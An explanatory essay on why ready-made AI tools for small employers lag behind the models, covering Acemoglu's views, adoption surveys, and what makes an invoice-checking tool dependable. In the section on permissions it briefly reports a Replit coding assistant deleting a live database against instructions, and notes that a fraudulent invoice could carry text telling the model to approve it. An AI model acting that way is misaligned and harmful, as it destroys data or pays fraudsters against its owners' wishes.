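# Why ready-made AI tools for employers lag behind the models

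## What is the missing layer, and who says it is missing?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many purposes. The best known are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies that train these models and sell access to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called model developers. Most people use a foundation model through a chatbot, where they type a question or upload a file.

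An employer's work moves through a regular order of steps, people, records and software, from a customer's first call to a paid invoice. This order is the employer's workflow. An application is a product that fits a model to one piece of the workflow, with its own interface, connections to the employer's data and checks on the output. Together, the applications between the models and the employers who might use them make up the application layer. Some economists think this layer is thin, and that this is a main reason why AI has spread slowly through firms and has so far done little for productivity. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel prize in 2024, makes this argument most plainly.

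Suppose an electrical contractor with 20 staff subscribes to a chatbot for help with finding faults on site and writing quotes. An electrician photographs a panel where one breaker keeps tripping and asks the chatbot why. A current model will read the labels in the picture and return a sensible list of causes. It will not have the building's wiring drawings, or the note a colleague wrote when the same breaker tripped in March, unless somebody finds and uploads them. The estimator, who prices the jobs, pastes in a customer's email and gets back a tidy quote, but the cable prices are not the wholesaler's and the labour hours are not based on the firm's past jobs. The estimator corrects both by hand and retypes the quote into the accounting package.

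A quoting application would fetch the wholesaler's prices, apply the firm's own hours, stop if the customer had left something out, and file the quote once the estimator had approved it. If the contractor could buy that application for a monthly fee and use it the same week with little or no engineering, it would have a ready-made tool, also called turnkey or off-the-shelf. If it paid programmers to write one, the result would be an in-house build, even if the programmers were outsiders. Either product might contain an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools and acting on the results. The programmers might start from an agent framework, reusable software for building agents. The contractor in the example has none of these, only a very good model and a text box.

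### The argument in steps

1. Foundation models are general. Nobody designed them around one employer's prices, drawings or customers.
2. Employers need specific results that they can depend on. What counts for them is reliability, which is how consistently a system gives an acceptable result across repeated tries and varied cases, as distinct from its best result. If one quote in ten is wrong and nobody knows which, the estimator has to check all ten.
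3. Few employers can close the distance themselves. Fitting a general model to one employer's task, data and standard of accuracy has a price, the last-mile cost. A tool also has to take over a certain amount of work before it costs less than the labour it saves, and that amount is its minimum viable scale. Firms hand work over when AI is cheaper than a person, not when a demonstration succeeds, as Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, puts it.
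4. Few suppliers close the distance for them by selling ready-made tools.
5. So adoption waits, and the productivity gains wait with it.

Hardly anyone disputes that the models are general or that employers need dependable results. The disagreement is over who should turn one into the other. Adoption stalls only if employers can't easily build their own tools and few suppliers sell good ones. The contractor, for example, could manage without programmers if a dozen suppliers sold a good quoting tool, or with few suppliers if it could build the tool itself over a weekend.

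Economists use the term "co-invention" for the further invention that users and application makers must do before a general technology is useful in a given business. Co-invention usually takes time, so a lag between models and tools is not surprising in itself. The dispute is over how long this lag will last and whether it is what is holding adoption back.

### What Acemoglu has said, and when

He first criticized the models. By early December 2025 he had told Bloomberg that users need either highly reliable information or models that faithfully carry out steps workers used to do. According to MIT News, he said models could do this with human supervision in a few places, including coding, "but in most places they cannot."

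He talked more about products in 2026, and that May he gave his views on AI apps in MIT Technology Review's *Three things in AI to watch, according to a Nobel-winning economist* (2026). An app has to offer more than easy access, because a chatbot is already at least as easy to open as a word processor. But a word processor is a finished product for a job that every office already has, and it doesn't need access to the firm's records. The contractor's chatbot becomes useful for quotes only after somebody has connected it to prices and hours and found out how often it makes mistakes.

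In June, Acemoglu described the kind of product he has in mind in an interview, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He asked for "a tool that reliably understands and distills the best research" in a field, fits it to the user's context and lets the user question it. He still thought that models were weak on hard tasks where the context is unclear, and that most research on AI and productivity relies too heavily on easy, well-defined tasks.

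The fullest exchange took place on 15 July 2026, in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, pressed Acemoglu on the low forecast for AI's effect on productivity that he had made in 2023 and 2024. Cowen pointed out that Anthropic had since become a trillion-dollar company and that the models seemed to be improving at an accelerating pace. Acemoglu agreed that the models had advanced faster than he had expected, but said the applications built on them, which he called crucial for widespread adoption, "have been developing pretty sluggishly." He said agents might make applications easier to produce, and that if small and medium-sized firms had many to take off the shelf within two or three years, "that would be a game-changer." He still expected progress to be somewhat slow, and would revise his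 estimates up "a little bit, but not radically."

This claim is more useful than most in the debate because events can contradict it. If plenty of off-the-shelf tools for small firms exist by 2029 and adoption and productivity have barely changed, the missing layer was not the main obstacle. The claim is also a judgement, since Acemoglu gave Cowen no count of applications and no figure for how fast they should have appeared. Cowen's point about revenue does not disprove it, because a model developer can earn a great deal from large customers with their own engineers while a 20-person contractor makes no progress with AI.

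Acemoglu explained his reasoning at greater length that same month in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, an essay for the first issue of The Humanist Review of AI, which the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) carries in translation. He argues that a breakthrough in infrastructure brings benefits only when combined with suitable applications, marketing that reaches potential users, and user feedback that helps the makers improve the product. He sees little of this in AI so far.

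Acemoglu's example is speech recognition. In 1997 Dragon Systems released Dragon NaturallySpeaking, the first program that could transcribe natural, continuous speech. Acemoglu, who had a repetitive strain injury in both arms, was an early user and found it close to 95% accurate even on the slow processors of the time. He expected rapid progress. Instead, the Belgian company Lernout & Hauspie bought Dragon in 2000 and went bankrupt within months. ScanSoft, later renamed Nuance, bought the product cheaply and gradually shifted its focus from consumers to medicine and business, and Microsoft kept that focus after buying Nuance in 2022. The underlying technology improved throughout, but by Acemoglu's account dictation on a PC is only slightly better than it was in 2000. The makers of Dragon 16 advertised 99% accuracy, but that figure assumes ideal conditions and leaves out the trouble users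 have dictating into other programs. A mistake in the remaining 1% can change the meaning of a sentence, so the user has to proofread every email.

This evidence comes from one devoted customer's experience of one product line, and a paper he wrote with two colleagues complicates it. In a discussion of software for delivery workers, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) says that real-time voice-to-text was virtually unknown on smartphones until Apple introduced its assistant Siri in 2011. So speech recognition reached the public through another company and on another device, some fourteen years after a program could already do the hard part. This still supports the claim that applications can lag far behind a technology, but it gives less support to the idea that the lag lasts until somebody repairs the original product.

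### What OpenAI says about unused capability

Model developers describe a similar gap. "Models are capable of far more than most organizations have embedded into workflows," OpenAI wrote in *The state of enterprise AI* (December 2025). The report draws on usage data from OpenAI's business customers and a survey of 9,000 workers in almost 100 enterprises. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least monthly, 19% had never tried its data analysis tool, 14% had never used a reasoning model and 12% had never used search. These were mostly occasional users, since the shares among daily users were only 3%, 1% and 1%. But the figures only measure whether someone has ever tried a tool, and a firm whose staff have all tried data analysis may still have no dependable way of producing a price quote.

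OpenAI has a commercial interest here, because it sells the capability that it describes as unused, and the foreword to its report mentions the revenue that comes from solving enterprises' problems. That interest shows more in its explanation of why the capability is unused than in the observation that it is. In its announcement of the report, OpenAI wrote that the main constraints on organisations are "no longer model performance or tooling, but rather organizational readiness and implementation." Acemoglu thinks good tools are scarce, whereas OpenAI thinks the tools exist and customers are not ready for them, which is a convenient view for a company that sells tools. OpenAI may still be right about the firms it can observe, which have already bought a business product and many of which have technical staff. Its figures cannot show whether a small contractor has the tooling it needs, because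 a contractor that found nothing worth buying is not in the data.

OpenAI's newer figures show a widening gap between its top and typical enterprise customers, but they don't explain it. *From assistance to execution* (August 2026) ranked these firms by output tokens per active user, a token being a small chunk of text that a model produces. In June 2026, the top tenth of firms produced 8.3 times as many as typical firms. Some gap is inevitable because OpenAI picked the top firms by the same measure, but that doesn't account for the ratio's rise from 2.6 in January. Tokens are a rough proxy for depth of use, because agents produce a lot of text while completing a task, and more text doesn't necessarily mean more value.

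Plugins, which bundle reusable instructions with connections to a company's data and software, offer a more telling comparison. For example, OpenAI describes a plugin that combines a sales team's playbook with its customer records so that an agent can draft a tailored proposal for review. That is close to what the electrical contractor lacks. In a given week, 21% of active users at the heaviest-using firms worked with plugins, compared with 9% at typical firms and 95% at OpenAI. OpenAI concluded that access alone may not be enough, and recommended investment in training, shared workflows, data infrastructure and governance. Acemoglu could accept nearly all of that list. If each customer must build its own data connections and procedures before an agent is useful, it has bought something well short of a ready-made tool. Whether to call the remaining work "tooling" or "organisational readiness"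 is partly a matter of words. The practical question is how much of it a supplier could do once for thousands of customers, and how much each firm must do for itself.

### Two meanings of "complementary"

Economists call two things complements when each is worth more in the presence of the other, like cable and conduit. Writers in this debate switch between two uses of the word. They may mean an application that complements a model, making the model worth more to an employer, or a tool that complements a worker, making the worker's skill worth more without replacing it. Acemoglu's remark to Cowen about sluggish applications is about complements to models, though much of his other writing is about complements to workers.

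Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson call the strict form of worker-complementing technology "pro-worker". They define it as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five kinds to show how demanding this definition is, and take most of their examples from electrical work.

| Kind of technology | Example from Acemoglu and colleagues | Effect on workers |
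|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper in place of a manual one | They do the same tasks faster; pay may rise or fall |
| Capital-augmenting | A better model of that electric stripper | Much the same: more output, uncertain pay |
| Automating | A robot that installs cabling on building sites | The robot takes over the task, and expertise in it loses value |
| Expertise-levelling | A pulse oximeter, which lets a medical technician read blood oxygen without a laboratory | Less expert workers gain; more expert ones face competition |
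| New task-creating | Ethernet, fibre-optic cabling, and heating and lighting that respond to occupancy | Electricians need new expertise, and it commands a price |

Only technologies that create new tasks are unambiguously pro-worker on this account, though most real products mix several kinds.

A shortage of applications is therefore not necessarily a shortage of tools that complement workers, and fixing one may not fix the other. If every contractor could buy a program that prices jobs without an estimator, that gap in the application layer would be filled, but estimators' skills would be worth less. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a similar product for aircraft maintenance, a hard hat with cameras and sensors that guides an untrained person through the repair. It would be a finished application, and it would lower mechanics' pay. They also compare Empowerment Companion, an assistant that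 gives custodial workers guidance on each job, with the app Amazon uses to direct and monitor its Flex delivery drivers. They guess that the two use similar technology but serve different purposes.

Conversely, a bare chatbot, with no application around it, can complement a worker quite well. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that an automation tool has to work almost flawlessly almost all the time, whereas a stethoscope or a laser level only has to make its user better at the job. If an unreliable chatbot lists six possible causes of a fault, an electrician can still benefit by rejecting four and testing the other two. The lack of dependable applications therefore seems to hold back automation more than assistance, although a chatbot with the building's drawings would plainly be more useful than one without them.

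Some products are complements in both senses. Schneider Electric, a large electrical company, built an Electrician's Assistant that takes photographs and descriptions of faulty equipment and suggests what to try next. It does this by matching them against a database of machines and past faults, most of which experienced electricians had documented. It also drafts maintenance reports for engineers to correct, which reportedly halves the time they take to finish them. This is roughly the fault-finding help that the 20-person contractor wants, and it came from a company with its own records and the means to build on them. Acemoglu and colleagues think that others could readily build similar tools for plumbers, building contractors and health-care workers. They attribute the shortage of such tools partly to market failure, but also allow that they "might not yet be widely available" simply because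 developers have focused on automation. Acemoglu makes the same complaint about agents in MIT Technology Review's *AI agents are not your coworkers*, saying that companies market them as replacements for people when they should be building them to improve what people can do.

In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans says that after reading the paper he still does not know what pro-worker AI is, and is not sure that anyone does. The Schneider case partly supports him. Its admirers expect it to raise demand for electricians and engineers, but they have no wage data and concede that it might also increase competition between novices and veterans. Whether a tool is pro-worker depends on what happens to pay and skill after employers adopt it, which nobody can tell from the product alone. The definition matters less for the narrower question of why AI spreads slowly. A quoting tool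 is an application whether it replaces the estimator or helps the estimator, and a contractor that can buy neither kind still has only its chatbot.

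## How many employers use AI, and in what form?

Estimates of the share of employers that use AI run from about a fifth to nearly nine-tenths. Statistical agencies report the lowest figures. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said yes, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running chart by the consultancy Kent Applied. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a Census working paper, also weights the answers by employment, so larger firms count for more. It found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year and that those firms employed 32% of workers. The headline figures from the ONS, the British statistics office, and Eurostat, the EU's, cover firms with at least ten employees.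 Eurostat's latest figure appears in the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

Other measures are much higher. Ramp, which runs a spending platform for businesses, counts how many of its customers pay for AI. The consultancy McKinsey surveys people at organisations around the world. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes both methods. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with central banks to survey senior executives, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia.

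| Measure | Who answers | What counts as use | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees, except farms | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | Sept–Oct 2026 | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | The same | The same | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Eurostat | EU firms with at least 10 employees | Use of AI technologies | 2025 | 20% |
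| ONS | UK firms with at least 10 employees | Use of at least one AI technology | June 2026 | 35% |
| Ramp | Nobody; Ramp looks at customers' payments | A payment for an AI product that month | Sept 2026 | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Senior executives in four countries | The firm currently uses AI | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 69% |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | May–June 2026 | Nearly nine in ten |

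### Why the estimates differ

Firm size explains part of the spread. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but only 27% of employment, while those with 250 or more make up under 1% of firms and 56% of employment. The Census Bureau's headline figure counts every firm equally, so it mostly describes very small businesses. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares that figure with a survey of executives by the Atlanta Fed, one of the central banks that worked with Yotzov and colleagues. The survey found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI in November 2025, whereas the Census Bureau found that 18% of firms had.

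Allen thinks the biggest reason for the gap is probably the mix of firms and how each survey counts them. But weighting by employment raises the Census figure only to 32%, which leaves 46 of the 60 percentage points unexplained.

Some of the remaining difference probably comes from who answers. A chief executive may know of projects that the person filling in the Census form hasn't heard about, and about one in ten Census respondents don't know whether the business uses AI. Executives may also feel some pressure to say their business uses it. A two-week window leaves out occasional users, and Allen suggests that Census respondents may still take the question to be about substantial use, because the Bureau first designed it that way. Only about 10% of the businesses approached for the working paper's data responded, according to a poster by Bonney and colleagues on the same work. That still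 left about 117,000 businesses, but it is hard to say whether AI users are more or less likely than others to fill in the form.

The Census figure also depends heavily on how the question is worded. In September 2023 the Bureau began asking whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", and 3.7% said yes. The share had reached about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. By Allen's calculation, the proportional increase was largest in manufacturing, at 159%, and much smaller in professional services, at 47%. This makes sense because a factory whose office staff draft emails with a chatbot is not using AI to produce goods, while a law firm doing the same might reasonably say it is using AI to produce services. Joining the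 two series would therefore overstate the growth in adoption.

The newer series does show a real rise, from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 19.8% in the period ending 3 May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Over the next five months it rose by almost another five percentage points. Bonney and colleagues had reported in the spring that about 22% of firms expected to be using AI by autumn, so adoption has slightly exceeded what businesses predicted.

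The next survey results may be harder to interpret. Since 19 October 2026, to comply with an executive order, the Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison (2026) wonders in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* whether the new name will change the answers.

Ramp avoids the problem of wording by looking at what businesses buy. In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026), Ramp argues that the old official rates of 3% to 9% were implausibly low, and results from the Bureau's own broader question largely support this. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample, and a payment shows only that a business bought a subscription, not that anyone uses it. The St. Louis Fed points out in *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) that Ramp's data also miss AI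 features inside other software and employees who use free tools. McKinsey's figure is even less representative of ordinary employers, since 36% of its respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

Despite its faults, the Census survey is the best of these sources for judging whether small and medium-sized employers lag. It suggests that about three-quarters of American businesses did not use AI in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026, almost four years after the release of ChatGPT.

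### Large firms and small ones

Willison averaged the six most recent Census surveys by number of employees:

| Employees | Share using AI, average to 4 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |

The smallest firms use AI slightly more than those with five to nine employees. Allen mentions earlier findings that young firms, which also tend to be small, are active users. A 20-person electrical contractor is in a size group where 23.8% of firms use AI, but the rate for its trade is probably lower. The St. Louis Fed found that industry matters much more than size in Ramp's data, and construction ranks second to last among the seven industries it lists. In Britain, ONS reports that 13% of construction businesses use AI, compared with 58% in information and communication.

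A large firm is also more likely to report using AI simply because it has more workers who might use it. Suppose that every worker had a 1% chance of using AI at work in a given fortnight, regardless of what colleagues did. About 18% of 20-person firms would then have at least one user, compared with 92% of 250-person firms. The actual gap between large and small firms is far narrower, perhaps because few managers would count one employee's chatbot as the business using AI. Bonney and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function, and the two groups only partly overlapped.

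### How much firms do with it

The Census Bureau asked firms about 15 business functions, and 57% of those using AI had it in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common. By task, 85% used generative AI for writing or editing, 50% to search for information or technical help and 47% to analyse documents. Two-thirds said that AI only augmented workers' tasks and neither replaced tasks nor created new ones.

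Those tasks look like ones an employee can do with a chatbot alone, whereas sourcing parts or scheduling production usually requires live data from the firm's systems. This pattern is consistent with a scarcity of applications, but it would also appear if good applications were plentiful and firms had started with the easiest uses.

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues describe similarly shallow use. More than two-thirds used AI themselves in a typical week, but for an average of only 1.5 hours. Over the previous three years, 89% reported no effect from AI on their firm's labour productivity, measured as sales per employee, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. But over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Executives in the US expected a productivity gain of 2.25%.

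"No effect" should be read with some caution, because sales per employee also move with prices, orders and hiring, and few finance chiefs could pick out a half-percent gain from AI among those changes. The three years also began around the time ChatGPT came out, and the survey ended in January 2026, so it doesn't cover the models released since. In McKinsey's later survey, which leans towards large organisations, 37% of respondents credited AI with some positive effect on earnings before interest and taxes. That is much more common than the effects Yotzov and colleagues found, but it also rests on what respondents believe, and most of them still reported no gain.

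British businesses are no further along. Among UK firms with at least ten employees that use AI, only 10% say they use it extensively, and 15% say more than half of their employees use it in daily work. The average number of AI technologies per firm using AI rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6 between late 2023 and June 2026, while the share of firms using any nearly tripled. Among firms that use AI, those with fewer than ten staff were more likely than the largest to report extensive use (17% against 9%). The ONS had only just added the question and treats the answers as early indications, partly because large firms were often unsure.

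Spending on AI suggests that employers do find some use for it, although consumers account for part of the total. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

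Some of the growth comes from existing customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, using it much more heavily. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), who all work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, studied the product's records. *How Organizations Use AI* reports that the amount of text it generated for customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that had signed up by June 2025. Customers used it for a wide range of work, including research, planning, data analysis, law and finance, but the most common uses were writing, communication and summarising information.

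This growth doesn't contradict the Census figures, because it can come from a fairly small number of well-equipped firms. US public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than those that didn't, and spent more heavily on research and administration. Small employers do lag, and most firms lag in how deeply they use AI, but this isn't true of the whole economy.

### Bought, adapted or built

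Eurostat has put the most direct question about where firms get their AI, though the detailed answers are old. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) draws on a survey from early 2021, when 8% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI. Users could give more than one answer:

- 53% had bought ready-to-use commercial software or systems.
- 38% used systems that outside providers had developed or modified.
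- 28% had developed their own, or had their own staff modify commercial ones.
- 22% had their own staff modify open-source software.

Small firms were less likely than large ones to pay for outside development (34% against 53%) or to have their own staff modify a commercial product (25% against 39%). Information and communication was the only industry in which most AI users (55%) developed their own. So firms in other industries mostly got their AI from suppliers, and one would expect adoption to depend on what those suppliers offered.

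These figures predate ChatGPT, and about a quarter of the users had AI for IT security, which is a different sort of purchase from a quoting tool. The share of EU businesses using AI has since risen from 7.7% to 20.0%, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. Most of today's users are therefore new, and they may get their AI in quite different ways from the earlier users.

More recent ONS data, from June 2026, break this down by industry. Free software was the most common route in manufacturing, wholesale and retail, accommodation and food, and administrative services. Firms in construction, information and communication, and professional services were more likely to buy outside software or ready-to-use services. British construction firms seldom use AI, but those that do tend to pay for a product. It is less clear what kind of product they buy, since chatbot subscriptions and quoting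 tools both count as ready-to-use software.

Large companies describe something closer to building AI systems. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) studied transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss their company's results with investors, from about 15,000 companies between January 2019 and September 2025. A language model first removed passages about AI that the company sold to others, then classified the rest, and finally looked for claims that the text didn't support. Schubert checked random samples by hand and used the errors to improve the model's instructions.

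Among the calls that mentioned investments to support generative AI, about a third referred to outside vendors. One in five mentioned customising models, one in five computing hardware, and 18% preparing and storing data. Internal chat tools came up in 16%, and connections to software from a model developer or other supplier in 15%. Nearly half of the calls that gave evidence of adoption credited earlier work in machine learning or analytics with making adoption easier. Schubert concludes that generative AI is "far from being an off-the-shelf solution available to all firms equally".

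That conclusion probably holds for these companies, but the percentages don't show how many bought AI and how many built it. The categories overlap, and a company that customises a model has usually got the model from somebody else. Earnings calls may well also exaggerate how much companies build, because managers choose what to tell investors and a custom system sounds more impressive than 5,000 chatbot subscriptions. Few employers the size of the contractor hold earnings calls.

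Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that the firm may be the wrong unit to classify. One company can have a purchased assistant, a forecasting model that it trained and a standard chatbot, so it has both bought and built its AI. Castellacci classifies each application separately, by whether the firm bought or built it, whether the use is new to the market or only to the firm, the type of technology, and its purpose. The first two criteria give four categories. A contractor that subscribes to a quoting tool its competitors already have is adopting. If it finds a new use for bought technology, it is co-inventing, a term most economists use more broadly. Building something it could have bought is "internalisation", and building something new to the market is innovation.

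Castellacci opens with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. In 2025, KPMG took an AI assistant that SAP sells with its business software and gave it 200,000 pages of internal documents about past software migrations, along with other project material. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. Competitors can buy the same assistant but not KPMG's archive, and much of the effort went into choosing which of three million documents to include. An adoption survey would count KPMG as a user whether or not it had done this work. Even a survey that asked how KPMG obtained the assistant would record only that it was bought, not the work that made it useful.

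The surveys provide even less information about non-users. Three electrical contractors might all tell the Census Bureau that they don't use AI, but for different reasons. One tried two quoting tools and dropped both because the prices they produced were wrong. Another would gladly pay for a good tool but hasn't heard of the one that exists. The third has a fast estimator and sees no reason to change. An adoption rate counts all three the same way, though only the first is clearly held back by a shortage of reliable tools. The Bureau has also asked non-users for their reasons, which is more direct evidence, but even a stated reason is hard to interpret without knowing what was on sale. To distinguish the three contractors, a survey would have to ask about one job at a time, such as pricing, and ask which products the firm knew of, which it had tried and why it stopped using them.

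## What has to be added to a model before an employer can rely on it?

Suppose the 20-person electrical contractor gets 300 supplier invoices a month, and the office manager checks each one against the order before paying it. One wholesaler bills the firm for ten reels of cable. The contractor ordered ten, but only eight arrived, and the price leaves out a discount the estimator negotiated in the spring.

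The office manager could upload the invoice and the order to a chatbot and ask whether they agree. A current model would correctly reply that the quantities match. But if the firm paid the invoice on that basis, it would pay for two reels of cable it didn't receive. The chatbot doesn't have the delivery note, which is still in a van, or the estimator's email, which contains the discount.

### From chatbot to invoice checker

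A dependable tool needs access to the firm's data. In this case, that means the order, the delivery note, the agreed prices and past invoices, which would show whether the wholesaler has sent the same bill twice. Someone has to scan delivery notes as they arrive and move the discounts from the estimator's inbox to a price list, because otherwise even a perfect model would compare the wrong documents.

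Anthropic's September 2025 *Economic Index* report found signs of this limit among businesses that connect their own software to Claude through its programming interface (API). It concluded that high-impact uses in complex fields depend on giving the model the right context, and suggested that the cost of modernising data and reorganising to gather that context may be a bottleneck for some firms. This is an inference from one developer's usage records. Models have improved a great deal since, but even a better model can't find a discount that nobody has written down.

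The model also needs instructions and examples. The contractor might accept a price difference below 1%, allow a delivery charge on small orders, and never accept a substitute brand of breaker without asking the electrician. A few dozen past invoices, with the office manager's decision on each, would show the model how to apply these rules. Without these, the model will apply a sensible general rule instead of the firm's, and perhaps a different one next time.

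Links to other software let the tool collect invoices from the inbox, look up orders in the accounting package and record the result there. Without these links, the office manager has to copy and paste, which can take longer than checking a paper invoice against a paper order.

Once a tool can write to the accounts, it needs permissions, meaning limits that the surrounding software enforces. The invoice checker may mark an invoice as matched, but it may not release a payment or change a supplier's bank details. Telling the model not to do these things is much weaker protection. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from the company Replit, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Outsiders write the invoices, so a fraudulent one could also include text telling the model to approve it.

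To find out whether all this works, the firm needs a test set, perhaps 200 past invoices with the right decision recorded for each, including plenty of awkward ones such as part deliveries and single bills that cover two orders. Public tests can help the firm choose a model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has one that uses 1,500 documents, including receipts and invoices, and another that checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded. Neither can show how well a model will handle invoices from this contractor's wholesalers.

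The recorded answers need checking too. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test for agents. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26, on which the models' measured accuracy was considerably higher. The office manager may have approved a few wrong invoices, and a test set built from those decisions would count the tool's correct rejections as errors.

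An agent can also make a mistake and still produce a correct result. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task as well as the final result. For example, an invoice checker might match a correct invoice to the wrong order and approve it because the two totals happen to agree. It would pass a test of the final result, but the same mistake could cost money the following month.

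Some checks on the output need no AI. Ordinary code can confirm that quantity times price equals the line total and that the firm hasn't already paid an invoice with the same number. If a check fails, the invoice goes to the office manager, who would otherwise have no sign that the approval might be wrong.

Staff need a quick way to correct errors, such as a screen that shows the three documents side by side and highlights the line that differs. Each correction should then go into the examples and the test set. Otherwise the office manager will fix the accounts by hand and the tool will make the same mistake next month.

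Monitoring means counting how often staff overrule the tool and checking a sample of the invoices it approved. Suppose a wholesaler redesigns its invoice and the tool starts reading the list price as the discounted price. Without monitoring, nobody may notice until the accountant does the year-end books.

Finally, somebody has to repair the tool when the model changes, because a new version can be worse at some tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 14 points below its predecessor on one coding test because it more often left out key facts, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Customers can't always keep the old version, either. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of its results because Google had retired it and was sending its traffic to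 Gemini 3.6 Flash. A firm with a test set can rerun it after such a change and adjust the instructions, rather than learning about any new errors from its suppliers.

Most of this is ordinary software and office work. A supplier could build the screen, the arithmetic checks, the monitoring and the links to common accounting packages once, then sell them to thousands of contractors. But the discounts, the tolerances and at least part of the test set are specific to each firm.

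Users of a finished tool see little of this work. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes Debrief, a tool for financial advisers at the bank Morgan Stanley. About 40 seconds after a client meeting, the adviser gets a summary, a draft follow-up email and updated client records. The tool relies on data pipelines that meet regulatory requirements, procedures for managing the risk of model errors, searchable document stores and an oversight group from several disciplines. Hasan and colleagues argue that a simple interface moves complexity from the user to the organisation's engineers, compliance staff and other specialists. Morgan Stanley employs such people, but the contractor would need a supplier to take on most of their work.

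### How small errors compound

Checking an invoice might take ten steps, from opening the email to recording the decision. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and all ten have to succeed, the chance of a correct result is *p*¹⁰. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job comes out right about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 60%. Each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time for the whole job to come out right 99% of the time.

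This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. In practice errors often cluster, which makes the overall success rate higher than the formula predicts. A blurred scan may cause errors in four steps, while a clean electronic invoice goes through without trouble. In the extreme case, where the same 5% of invoices cause every error, a ten-step process with a 95% success rate at each step also succeeds 95% of the time overall.

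Checking and retrying can help even more. Suppose a check after each step catches every error, and the model retries once with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and all ten succeed about 98% of the time. If the check catches only four errors in five, all ten succeed about 89% of the time.

Retrying works less well on errors that repeat. If half the errors recur on every attempt and the other half disappear on the second, even a perfect check raises the share of invoices handled correctly to only about 78%. The check still helps because the tool can pass the remaining 22% to the office manager instead of approving them. The programmers also have to choose carefully which steps the tool repeats, because rereading a document does no harm but recording an invoice twice may lead the firm to pay it twice.

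### How reliable the latest models are

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, measures how consistently models answer simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer every question in a group correctly on all four of four tries, which takes 16 correct answers. The five models averaged 86%.

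Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in about 49% of the groups, but it did so in 80.5%, because it tended to fail repeatedly on particular questions and answer the rest correctly every time. Its errors on different variants within a group, though, were close to independent. An employer's tool may therefore handle one invoice well and still fail on a very similar one.

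Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six recorded attempts, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Retrying helps only with the second kind. Asking a different company's model for a second opinion may not solve the problem either, since in one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

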